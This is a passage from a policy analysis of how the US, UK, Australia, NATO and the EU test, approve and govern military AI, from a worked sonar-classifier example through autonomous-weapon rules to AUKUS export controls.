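| NATO principles and review board | Project owners assess NATO's own projects; members decide for themselves | Six principles; a process standard, once issued | NATO bodies for their own systems; each member for its own | Principles, with a process standard promised |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Development team, then a separate verification team | Targets that the project sets for its operating conditions | From the organisation concerned up to ministers, depending on risk | Processes, with parts of a test method |
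| Australian Department of Defence, 2026 policy | Not specified | Five principles and "well-defined use cases" | The Accountable Officer at each stage | Processes |
| Pentagon testing manual | Developers, then operational testers with their own data | Measures and scores that the programme chooses | The official who decides on fielding, separate from the testers | Test methods, in part |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Advice only | Existing standards, and new ones it recommends | Nobody | Advice on processes and testing |

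None of them contains a pass mark.

### A sonar classifier under each set of rules

Suppose Australia, Britain and the United States build a classifier that sorts sonar contacts into submarines, ships and marine life, and that patrol aircraft crews treat its labels as advice.

The three governments require mostly the same processes. All want the team to define what the classifier is for, put somebody in charge of its risks and keep checking it after fielding. Britain and the United States also want testers to use data that the developers did not use. A single file could therefore serve all three countries with some editing, if it contained a description of the training recordings, an analysis of hazards and a list of known weaknesses. Such a file would not conflict with NATO's principles or the European white paper. It would save a lot of work, because each partner would otherwise have to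 assemble its own file about the same model.

The trouble starts with vocabulary. British and American rules give different names to the sets of recordings that a team uses.

| Purpose of the recordings | British term | American term |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model | Training data | Training set |
| Adjusting the model and deciding when it is good enough | Test data | Validation set |
| A common measure for developers and testers | No separate term | Test set |
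| A check by people who did not build the model | Verification data | Independent test set |

Suppose a British team reports that the classifier finds 95% of submarines on its "test data". An American reader would probably assume that the developers had not used those recordings for tuning. But in British usage, the developers may have kept adjusting the model until it did well on them, and it might find only 85% on new recordings. The American might then approve a worse model than intended, even though both teams had followed their own rules. The partners could prevent this with a one-page glossary, if they noticed that their definitions differed.

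The partners must also decide whose recordings to hold back from training. British verification data should include cases on and beyond the edge of the intended conditions, and the American independent set must include some conditions that are new to the model. A single set could meet both requirements, but only if the partners collected it with both in mind and kept it away from all three development teams. If they pooled every useful recording to train the first version, they would have to send aircraft out to record more for testing.

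A shared rule can also produce different pass marks. Suppose that British crews with their present equipment recognise 85% of submarine sounds, that Australian crews recognise 75%, and that both countries apply the British test of equivalence. A classifier that recognises 80% would pass in Australia and fail in Britain, and both results would be correct. A report that the model had passed in Australia would therefore be useless to the Royal Air Force unless it also gave the Australian baseline.

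Secrecy rules could stop allies from continuing to share a model. Under JSP 936, a model must be classified at least as highly as the data used to build it, and officials must consider whether combining data makes the result more sensitive. If Britain retrained the shared classifier on recordings from a secret patrol, the new model would be at least secret too. Australian contractors who had tested the previous version might then not be allowed to see the new one, even though it would need retesting.

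Australian and British requirements may also conflict over whether a system's decisions must be explainable. The Australian policy requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning model, and relies on testing to show how the system performs overall. Whether these positions conflict depends on what Australian officials mean by "traceable". If a log of which sound led to which label is enough, the classifier meets both requirements. If they want to know why a sound led to a label, British test evidence won't satisfy them.

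Approval might also take longer in one country than in another. Britain pays special attention to AI used to apply force, so moving the classifier from an aircraft, where it advises a crew, to an armed underwater drone would probably raise its risk rating and send it to more senior officials. The Australian policy does not require more senior approval for riskier uses, although the controls must be proportionate. The partners' rules on autonomous weapons, which differ, would also apply to an armed drone.

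British officials would also need to settle whether the classifier was foreign. JSP 936 has separate rules for AI that Britain did not develop. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if Britain will train it further. The rule is weaker when British AI goes to a partner, as the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The directive does not specify which rule covers a model that three countries wrote together. The cautious reading is that Britain checks everything that comes back from a partner, including its own model after Australia has retrained it.

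### Fragmentation and the case for similar processes

In *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, Kliman (2026), writing in a personal capacity, concluded that the United States and its allies "have yet to adopt a foundational standard" for military uses of AI. Kliman expects that without at least a baseline for specific uses, allies will struggle to field systems that work together. If they write conflicting standards into their rules, technology and investment could split into separate pools.

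Kliman's argument is mostly about what militaries may use AI for, particularly in targeting, where American and European views have diverged. Agreement on those uses would not settle how to test a sonar model. But NATO's lack of a standard is evidence that Kliman's judgement holds for testing too.

NATO prioritizes interoperability, while the EU prioritizes control over its own technology and industry. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, considers "unmanaged decoupling" between the two a greater danger than competition between their approaches, because it could leave allies unready in a crisis. The foundation expects the next two to three years to be decisive.

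For example, a Dutch company might develop a sonar classifier with EU money and produce evidence to meet an EU standard. If NATO's standard required different evidence, the company would have to produce that too, or the Dutch navy might lack approval to use the classifier in a NATO task group. Britain, which is in NATO but not the EU, would have helped write only the NATO standard, and Australia would have helped write neither.

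This may be avoidable. Most EU members also belong to NATO, so the same defence ministries would be writing both sets of rules. Neither organisation has published a finished standard for testing military AI, so there is little to decouple yet. The foundation's remedy is "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for governance. That might align principles and processes, but the Dutch company would still need to know how each side wanted it to count detections.

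The AUKUS partners have a more immediate problem, since the first undersea payloads of their signature project are due in 2027. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* (2026), Gerald Mako, a Cambridge research affiliate, points out that the three countries approach software assurance and certification for autonomous systems differently, and that this field is less developed at sea than in aviation. The article gives no examples of the differences, but the sonar case provides several. Mako also warns that if the partners share data unevenly, their systems may behave differently in the same conditions, and crews would then trust them less.

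Johnson made the opposing case in 2024. If a country whose process is aligned with the Pentagon's certifies a model, Johnson said, "we may not have to run it through our process", which would save a great deal of time. On this view, allies each need a competent process similar to the others', rather than a single standard.

Military aviation is good evidence that allies can rely on each other's assurance without a common standard. Britain recognises Australian and American airworthiness authorities, although each country keeps its own rules. Using similar processes also leaves each government free to change its rules quickly, while a NATO standard needs 32 members to agree. AI changes so fast that a detailed common standard could be out of date when it appeared, and a bad one would spread its mistakes to every country that used it.

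But British officials still have to understand the results of an authority they recognise in order to analyse its work. With similar processes, a British officer could be confident that American testers had held back some recordings and calculated recall, but would not know whether the recordings came from rough seas or whether the testers counted an alarm that the operator ignored. Johnson said "may", and CDAO's current description of the toolkit does not mention allies.

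How similar allies' standards need to be therefore depends on the decision the software supports. For software that sorts maintenance records, an ally's statement that it followed a sound process is probably sufficient, because mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. For a classifier that helps to decide whether a contact is hostile, the partners also need a shared test method, though they could still set their own pass marks. France, Germany, Britain and the United States already use common test procedures for conventional equipment while setting their own requirements.

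Kliman would start with uses that are further from the use of force, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing intelligence and surveillance data. Sonar classification that only advises a crew falls into the last group, so it would be a reasonable place to begin. A NATO plan could have helped. In May 2024 Nguyen proposed a pilot in which members would label and share underwater data, possibly using recordings from a naval exercise, and listed sonar among the sources. Common labels would give testers in every country the same definition of a submarine contact. However, the wider project was for public and unclassified information, and navies tend to classify their best recordings of submarines.

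## Partners' differing rules on autonomous weapons

A sonar classifier that only advises an aircrew raises few questions about who decides to use force. If the partners put the same classifier on an armed underwater drone and let the drone fire at whatever the classifier labels a hostile submarine, they have built an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Allies' rules on such weapons differ in wording, but more importantly, some impose prohibitions while others only require prior review by senior officials.

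### The American directive

The main American rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who chooses the area, time and kind of target before launch may have exercised enough judgment.

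A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular formation of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself at the end of its flight. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because its operator has selected a class of targets rather than a specific group.

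In the United States, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the research chief joining the first and the acquisition chief the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or asks an operator for input if it cannot. They also need a legal review and, before fielding, results from realistic tests.

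Some weapons can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, for example by shooting down incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools or unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the P-8 sonar software or, probably, much of the AUKUS undersea equipment. The British-led non-kinetic effector might fall under the last exemption if it is non-lethal and its users aim it only at equipment.

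The United States does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Its forces need approval to develop or field certain types, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. When the 2023 text of the policy came out, Breaking Defense reported that it clarified the process without adding major new limits on development. Congress included a provision on notification of waivers in the 2026 defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

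The testing rules are stricter than the rules on human judgment. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whether or not it needs senior review. Testers must check that changes made after the first operational tests have not damaged critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require separate tests for each new "operating state" (roughly, each mode), and may require the whole weapon to be retested if the way it moves between states changes. The Director's office lost about half its staff in 2025.

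The US directive on autonomous weapons does not bind allies. When the United States sells or transfers such a weapon, the directive requires the usual security and disclosure checks but does not set how much human judgment the recipient's crews must exercise. A particular sale may still carry its own conditions.

### Britain, Australia and the European Defence Fund

Britain's directive on dependable AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the policy that preceded it, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The 2022 policy is the closest Britain comes to a ban, since it rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. But the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that involvement can mean limits that people set on the system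 beforehand, as well as live supervision. A British drone might therefore attack a target that no one had specifically approved, provided that officers had set tight enough limits.

Australia has published less. Its 2026 policy requires lawful use, adherence to values and proportionate controls, but contains no working standard for how much a commander must decide. The Cove article compares the American, British and NATO wordings and concludes that Australia has not chosen between them. It describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's software and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" In practice, according to the article, Australians "operate to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool", which means that Australia takes on a partner's rule without deciding to. This is one practitioner's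 account, and it concerns software that recommends targets rather than weapons that attack by themselves.

In September 2025, 42 states told the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons that they wanted "meaningful human control". Australia was not among them, and it has co-sponsored papers in the group with Britain and the United States.

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development among EU members. The 2021 regulation that set it up bars it from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible. The ban applies only to EU money, so a member state can still pay for such a weapon from its own budget.

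The word "possibility" is also open to interpretation. A drone with two modes, one of which asks a person first, offers the possibility of control. A strict reader would say that possibility disappears once someone switches to the other mode.

| Rule | Wording | What it forbids | What it sends to review or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Developing or fielding a non-exempt autonomous weapon without senior approval or a waiver | Any type of autonomous weapon can be approved |
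| British policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that select and attack targets with no such involvement | How much involvement a given use needs |
| Australian policy | No working standard for human control | Unlawful weapons | Which controls are proportionate |
| European Defence Fund | "meaningful human control" | EU funding for lethal weapons that rule out such control in strikes on humans | Anything a member state pays for itself |

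### Washington's change of direction

Until recently the allies' positions seemed to be converging. In 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action of REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. The blueprint is non-binding and bans nothing, but it says humans should be appropriately involved in military uses of AI, including decisions on force. The United States has since moved away from it, as Kliman notes, and did not sign the declaration at the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

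The Pentagon's AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, is based on the view that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The magazine inferred that earlier internal restraints were open to reassessment.

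The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute, which went to court, matters to allies because a shared weapon may contain a commercial model, and the partners must then reconcile the company's terms of use with their own rules. If one government drops the supplier halfway through a programme, the partners must also test a replacement model.

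On 5 June, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version publicly available to allies' engineers and lawyers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Most weapons take years to develop, so a joint programme could face several American rewrites before its first delivery.

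It is unclear how the rewrite will change the directive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked what would offset those risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgment. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, including duties to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share test details with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.

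Others want better definitions. A July article on Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which it said could lead to dangerous mistakes in the field. CSIS proposed treating the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a sonar classifier that feeds an attack could come under the directive even though it carries no weapon, and a model that allies now share as a decision aid might need review by senior American officials.

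### The case for speed and the European reply

The White House argues that rivals are fielding AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, while earlier administrations slowed American forces with needless bureaucracy and left them dependent on single suppliers. It also argues that faster adoption protects troops and allows more precise operations that harm fewer civilians.

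Responsibility stays with commanders, and the memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the military is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Missile defence, one of the uses under discussion, is the easiest to justify because a person may have no time to confirm each shot.

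The Pentagon is also reorganising to move faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the planned command for drones and robots is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

European criticism stems from the failure of two assumptions about the United States. ICDS (2026), the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, recalls that allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI, and that American leadership held the effort together. Europeans assumed that Washington would stay within that consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with it.

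According to the centre, competition with China has led the United States to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. The United States now prioritises speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about safe, transparent and accountable use and do not treat speed as a goal in itself. A European force could therefore own American weapons whose software no longer fits European principles.

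European armies use AI unevenly and depend on American models. ICDS therefore wants Europe to field military AI faster, coherently and safely, and to build an AI industry that can manage without the United States.

The memorandum still requires testing, and the 2023 directive has not visibly changed, so saying that the United States has "cast aside" its rules goes further than the public documents support. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) more accurately describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Still, Europeans have reason to worry about where the rules are heading. The memorandum calls for AI that is interoperable across American national security agencies, and its only passage on allies is about sharing intelligence on foreign AI.

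The deeper disagreement is over whether obeying the law is enough. Under "any lawful use", a weapon that passes legal review and has a responsible commander is acceptable. Many Europeans want to limit further which decisions software may take, even where existing law might permit them. Better test results wouldn't settle this, since even a drone that never made a mistake would still be attacking people without human approval.

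### One drone, three rules

Suppose three allies design an armed drone together. In confirm mode, its software asks a person before each attack. In automatic mode, it attacks without asking. Partner A allows both modes after a senior review. Partner B has no settled rule and uses only confirm mode for now. Partner C forbids automatic mode.

Each partner can run 300 trials and tests only the modes it plans to use. A plans to use both modes, so it runs 150 trials on each. No trial ends in an attack on the wrong target. As before, three divided by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate.

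| Way out | Trials in confirm mode | Upper bound | Trials in automatic mode | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule governs the design | 900 | 0.33% | Mode removed | None needed |
| National software settings | 750 | 0.4% | 150 | 2% |
| National limits on use | 750 | 0.4% | 150 | 2% |
| C leaves | 450 | 0.67% | 150 | 2% |

If C's rule governs the design, engineers leave automatic mode out. Shared testing works best under this design because every trial is useful to all three partners. The design puts A at a disadvantage in combat, since a drone that needs an operator's permission to attack is useless once an enemy jams its radio link, unless the attack can wait. A may then add automatic mode to its own version. If A is the United States, that version would probably need senior review and new tests, and the 600 trials that B and C ran would be weak evidence about it.

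With national software settings, the partners share one program, and each government locks the modes it does not allow. C's crews cannot select automatic mode, so C has little reason to test it. That is fine while the lock works, but if an update breaks it, C's crews will be flying a drone in a mode that C has never tested. The only evidence on that mode will be A's 150 trials, perhaps run in quite different waters. The partners therefore have to test the lock itself after every update.

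Partners must also settle who controls the lock on a drone's attack mode. Under Memorandum 11, American agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A British manufacturer holding the key to an American drone's attack mode would be a problem under that rule, so each government would probably need to hold the key to its own drones.

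The partners could recover some of the lost evidence at little cost by having the drone, in confirm mode, record the target it has selected before the operator answers. If the same software picks targets in both modes, the 600 trials that B and C ran would then also test the choice of targets in automatic mode. They would provide much less evidence about what the drone does next, such as whether it breaks off when a fishing boat drifts into the area. C's parliament might also object to helping improve a weapon that C has renounced.

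Under national limits on use, all the drones have both modes, and orders and training keep C's crews from using the automatic one. The number of trials is the same as with software locks, but the protection is weaker, because a crew under attack can disobey an order more easily than it can bypass a lock. C's safety officials would have to approve equipment containing a working mode that nobody in C had tested. They should at least ask for a test of whether a tired operator can select it by accident. B is in an awkward position too, because without a rule of its own, its crews may use whatever default the designers chose.

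If C leaves, A and B lose a third of the testing budget and 300 of the 750 confirm-mode trials, leaving 450. C then has to build or buy its own drone and start collecting evidence from scratch. C could also leave in part, by sharing the vehicle and its sonar but not the weapon. The partners would then continue to test navigation and detection jointly, and would test only the attack separately.

### Which way out programmes take

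The European Defence Fund is the clearest case of a strict rule governing a weapon's design, because the Fund applies its condition before it pays out any money. A company that wants EU funding has to settle at the start how humans will control the weapon, and a government that wants a fully automatic version has to find other funding.

The F-35 is the nearest precedent for national settings in a shared weapon. Its partners fly the same aircraft, but the US Air Force and the allies had separate teams to reprogram its electronic-warfare systems. This is only an analogy, because those settings concern enemy radars rather than permission to attack, but it suggests that countries will accept the cost of maintaining different software when they have a reason to.

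National limits on use are probably the most common arrangement, because partners do not have to agree on them while engineers are designing the system. Rules of engagement are already national. The Cove article proposes, as one check, that a legal officer ask whether a strike is authorised under Australian rules, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects. It also suggests that the arrangement can be weak when a country has not written down its own standard.

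Allies can opt out of part of a joint system more easily when its parts are developed separately. In the first stage of the AUKUS undersea project, each country develops payloads that the others may buy, so a navy that objects to an autonomous strike payload can buy the sonar without it. Opting out is harder for a partner in a single joint fighter, such as the one that Britain, Italy and Japan are building. Those three governments have published no common rule on whether drones flying with that fighter could attack without human confirmation.

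An AUKUS partner seems unlikely to withdraw over principle. All three governments leave room for some attacks that no person has individually confirmed, and Kliman thinks that differences over military AI are smaller outside the transatlantic relationship. A more likely problem is that the United States will test an automatic mode thoroughly while Britain and Australia test only the mode they expect to use. The three governments have not said publicly which modes the undersea project's strike payloads will have or which navy will test them.

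## The argument that joint programmes spread common standards

The AUKUS governments have not publicly agreed how to test an armed undersea drone. People who favour joint programmes often expect agreement to come out of the work itself, because engineers from several countries solve the same problems and take the solutions home. Their argument has four steps:

1. Allies that operate together need compatible systems.
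2. Compatible systems need common tests.
3. The engineers and officials who run those tests carry the methods home.
4. Methods used in one programme become national practice.

Most of this argument comes from two scholars. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that allies must make their AI systems and data compatible, and that even narrow agreements would yield lessons for the full range of military operations. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), Zoe Stanley-Lockman wanted the Pentagon to use its existing agreements with allies to align testing and exchange staff. The conclusion depends on all four steps of the argument, so if each step held independently in four programmes out of five, all four would hold in only about two out of five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

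### From compatible systems to common tests

The easiest step to accept is that allies need compatible systems. In Afghanistan, more than three dozen countries contributed troops to the NATO-led force, and at first their computer networks generally could not communicate. NATO planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which worked so well that the alliance based a permanent successor on it. But members of a shared network need common message formats, which they can adopt without making judgements in the same way. Lin-Greenberg concedes that building interoperable AI is a very different task.

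Allies can also avoid much of the problem by choosing work that raises few disputes. The United States and Singapore limited their 2019 military AI agreement to humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.

The argument is weaker when it moves from compatible systems to common tests. Britain's Excalibur could launch an American torpedo in September 2026 without the two navies agreeing on how well a torpedo should find its target. The American scheme for testing foreign equipment also suggests that a common method is unnecessary. Stanley-Lockman counts 280 of its projects over 40 years that led to purchases, and cites them to show that international testing helps interoperability. It evidently does, but American forces can test and buy an ally's product without any country changing its test rules.

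AI gives allies a better reason to share some tests, because they may train one model on their combined data. Lin-Greenberg warns that an enemy could "poison" this data by inserting false examples, and would probably attack the ally with the weakest protection. If three navies train a sonar classifier on pooled recordings, tampering with the British archive also damages the model on Australian aircraft. Each partner therefore has a selfish reason to want the same checks on all the data.

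Stanley-Lockman proposes working groups to agree on common ways to document the origin of data and models, test resistance to attack, and use past results to work out which failures are most likely. She notes that allies may hesitate to share test data that reveals weaknesses. Partners will therefore probably agree on how to check the data that goes into a shared model before they agree on how to measure its performance.

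Some technical fixes would reduce even that pressure. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result from several countries' data while keeping each country's contribution secret. This could persuade a nervous ally to contribute. But the allies could not inspect each other's data, so they would have to trust each other's checks or build automatic ones into the system.

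### How methods travel home

Stanley-Lockman notes that American test agreements already allow the Pentagon to post staff to allied facilities for cooperative projects. The working groups on autonomous vehicles with Germany and Italy are a modest version of the same idea. Military airworthiness is a better place to see whether such contacts change national rules, because its record is longer and mostly public.

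Air Vice-Marshal Martin Clark, then technical director of Britain's Military Aviation Authority, described in AEROSPACE's *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015) how European countries came to write common rules for military aircraft. In the early 2000s each country had its own rules and little interest in changing them. As defence budgets shrank, governments paid more attention to the cost of international programmes. Britain proposed common rules, and in November 2008 the 26 participating states of the European Defence Agency set up a forum to write them. The forum modelled its European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs) on civil aviation rules, and four task forces, two with British chairs, drafted them.

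Britain was the only country that belonged to the European forum, NATO's airworthiness committee and a similar group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It introduced the other two bodies to the European procedure for recognising a foreign regulator. The American airworthiness council then wrote its own detailed procedures based on the European one.

So people do carry methods with them. But the people Clark describes were regulators who met on standing committees, and those committees could have done the same work if their members had bought all their aircraft from one another. Joint programmes supplied the motive for that work, because different national rules made the programmes expensive.

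There is less evidence that a method used in one programme becomes national practice. According to the European Defence Agency, before the forum's work countries harmonised their rules only within individual programmes and had to start again with each new one. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain kept separate national systems even though they were already building the Eurofighter together.

Besides the 2008 mandate, defence ministers declared in November 2009 that they wanted the common airworthiness requirements written into national regulations early, according to the European Defence Agency's *MAWA Frequently Asked Questions*. Germany's version of the certification rules is now binding on its armed forces, according to the Bundeswehr's *A1-275/3-8901* (2024). Britain replaced its own standard for approving maintenance organisations with one based on the European text, and by early 2015 had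 approved 34 organisations at 64 sites.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the European Defence Agency's *EDA Military Airworthiness Conference 2025* (2025), "We all speak EMAR." But each country decides which parts to adopt, so their versions differ. Britain declined the requirements on licensing and training maintenance staff because it expected little benefit from them.

### The Protector drone

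The Protector is a favourable example of a common standard in use. It is the British version of the MQ-9B, a large remotely piloted aircraft made by the American company General Atomics. On 29 April 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave it a Military Type Certificate, which allows the Royal Air Force to fly it without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. General Atomics says it is the first maker of large uncrewed aircraft to earn such a certificate through rigorous compliance with STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft. Janes (2025) reported that the RAF was to field 16.

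The company had aimed for certification since it began the MQ-9B in January 2014, and says it invested more than $500 million over 11 years. It added protection against lightning, fire and ice, and tested the airframe for the equivalent of 120,000 flight hours, three times its planned life. Linden Blue, the chief executive, said customers need the certificate because it will open civil airspace to their flights. Belgium, Canada, Poland, Japan, Taiwan and India have also ordered MQ-9Bs. A company with that many customers would much rather meet one demanding standard than several national ones.

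But Britain bought the drone, which an American company designed, and customers' demand for access to airspace would explain the result without any joint design. The standard, NATO's *STANAG 4671*, did not come from a joint programme either. A French-led NATO subcommittee prepared the draft, and formal ratification began in May 2007, according to FlightGlobal. That was more than six years before General Atomics started on the aircraft. The standard takes most of its approach from American and European civil codes for small aeroplanes.

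Defenders of the diffusion argument could reasonably reply that partners in a joint programme are often one another's customers. In the first stage of the AUKUS undersea project, each navy may buy payloads that the others have developed, and could refuse those that fail to meet a common standard. But a buyer can insist on a standard only if somebody has written one, as in the case of General Atomics, which had a detailed text to work from.

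No equivalent text exists for the AI in a drone. DASA, the Australian regulator, notes that STANAG 4671 does not cover sense-and-avoid, the release of weapons, the military role of the aircraft, or flight in which the aircraft's actions are unpredictable. General Atomics also keeps the Protector's mission software strictly separate from the software that keeps it in the air. This is good engineering, because a fault in a sensor program should not bring down the aircraft, but it also means that the airworthiness certificate provides almost no evidence about any AI that might one day pick out targets for the crew.

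### AUKUS and American export rules

AUKUS has changed national law in one field, export controls, which are the rules on who may receive a country's military technology. Although these rules do not govern testing, they are useful evidence of what happens when three allies of unequal power try to align their laws.

The United States regulates arms exports mainly through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 2023 Congress debated whether to exempt Australia and Britain from much of the licensing. *AUKUS enablers* (Greenwalt and Corben, August 2024) explains that the dispute was about whether the allies' own controls were "comparable". One camp, led by Republicans, judged the allied systems by whether they worked, and offered bills that would have granted near-blanket exemptions. The Biden administration and senior Democrats wanted the allies' rules to match the American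 ones closely in design as well as effect.

Those who wanted the allies' controls to match American ones closely cited Chinese attempts to get at Australian and British defence insiders. They also cited a former US Marine pilot who was accused of training Chinese military pilots and whom Australia apparently had no legal means to extradite. Senator James Risch, a Republican, found the demand "a little ironic", because the publicly known thefts by China had been from the United States. The administration, which wanted a close match, prevailed. Congress allowed the exemptions only after the president had certified that each ally had comparable controls, and in practice the State Department decided whether they were comparable.

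The State Department applied the test literally. Suppose an engineer in Sydney gives a foreign colleague in the same office the password to a database of weapon designs. American officials treat this as a "deemed export", even though nothing has crossed a border. Australia and Britain argued that their laws already covered such cases in a different form, but the department was not satisfied. In 2024 Australia passed two acts that brought its controls closer to the American model.

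Greenwalt and Corben conclude that the reform relied on Australia and Britain copying American controls, and that the three countries never developed a joint standard. This was partly a choice. Kevin Wolf, an American specialist in trade controls, argued in 2024 that allies could have comparable systems without identical rules. Canada, too, had to copy more of the American regulations to secure its exemption after American missile technology leaked through it to Iran and China in the late 1990s.

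The Australian Department of Defence reported that by mid-2026 about 620 Australian entities had registered to use the licence-free arrangement and had filed nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers. It said the arrangement had enabled more than A$460 million of exports to Britain and the United States without permits. The department did not estimate how much of this trade would have happened under the old permits, and its total does not separate joint development from ordinary sales.

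Greenwalt and Corben estimated that the exemptions would cover about 70% of defence trade between Australia and the United States by volume and 80% by value. The remainder includes much of what Pillar II is meant to cover. Items on the Excluded Technologies List still need licences, and the list deliberately includes technologies central to the partnership, partly because of concerns about American competitiveness and espionage. Greenwalt and Corben called the result a free-trade zone that was "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". Controls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among states to limit the spread of missiles and certain drones, remain a particular barrier.

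In May 2026 the three defence ministers backed practical steps to shorten the list, according to Defence Industry Europe's *AUKUS defence ministers announce first Pillar II project*. Australia has been lobbying Congress to change the treatment of missile-control items in the 2027 defence act. So even after Australia rewrote its own law, how much the partners could share still depended on a vote in Congress.

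Australia would probably not have made these changes without AUKUS, since treaties signed in 2007 and a reform in 2017 had both failed to free up the trade. It made them because the United States set them as a condition for access to technology that its allies wanted, not because engineers working side by side had persuaded anyone.

### Convergence toward the strongest partner

European standards can also influence American ones. The European regulators based the first version of their certification handbook on an American military one, but the Americans later copied the European procedure for recognising foreign regulators. Each side may have copied what it needed. Pentagon policy required the American services to assure the airworthiness of foreign aircraft in which their people flew, and Britain had helped write a usable procedure. The Americans could copy it without giving up any control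 over their own technology.

Lin-Greenberg similarly expects states that master AI early to play a leading part in writing an alliance's norms and standards, even if they are otherwise weak. He compares them to Estonia, whose expertise gave it a leading role in NATO's cyber doctrine. On this view, the "strongest" partner is the one that has something the others need, such as a large archive of labelled recordings or a test method that works.

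In AUKUS, the country whose standards spread will usually be the United States, which has by far the largest budget and the most detailed public manual on testing military AI. Outside proposals also tend to start from American programmes. The United States Studies Centre recommended an AUKUS version of Replicator, the Pentagon's scheme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and closer links with the Joint Fires Network, an American system that uses AI to combine battlefield data. If Australia and Britain join programmes like these after Americans have settled the design, they will probably adopt the American tests as well.

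Convergence toward the strongest partner spreads that partner's standard, whether strict or loose, though people who make the diffusion argument generally present diffusion as good news. Stanley-Lockman, for example, connects cooperation on testing with democratic values and AI safety. If Australia, whose policy names no test method, copied the American requirement to test on data that developers never see, its testing would improve. But if the Pentagon's turn toward speed led it to drop the requirement, the same copying would spread the weaker practice.

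Allies also face different pressures in export control and AI testing. Under the export rules, a partner that relaxes its controls risks suspension from the licence-free arrangement, so the strongest partner's power pushes the others toward stricter rules. A partner that tests AI more strictly than the United States faces no such penalty, but it pays for the extra trials and receives equipment later, which will matter to a navy that wants payloads in 2027.

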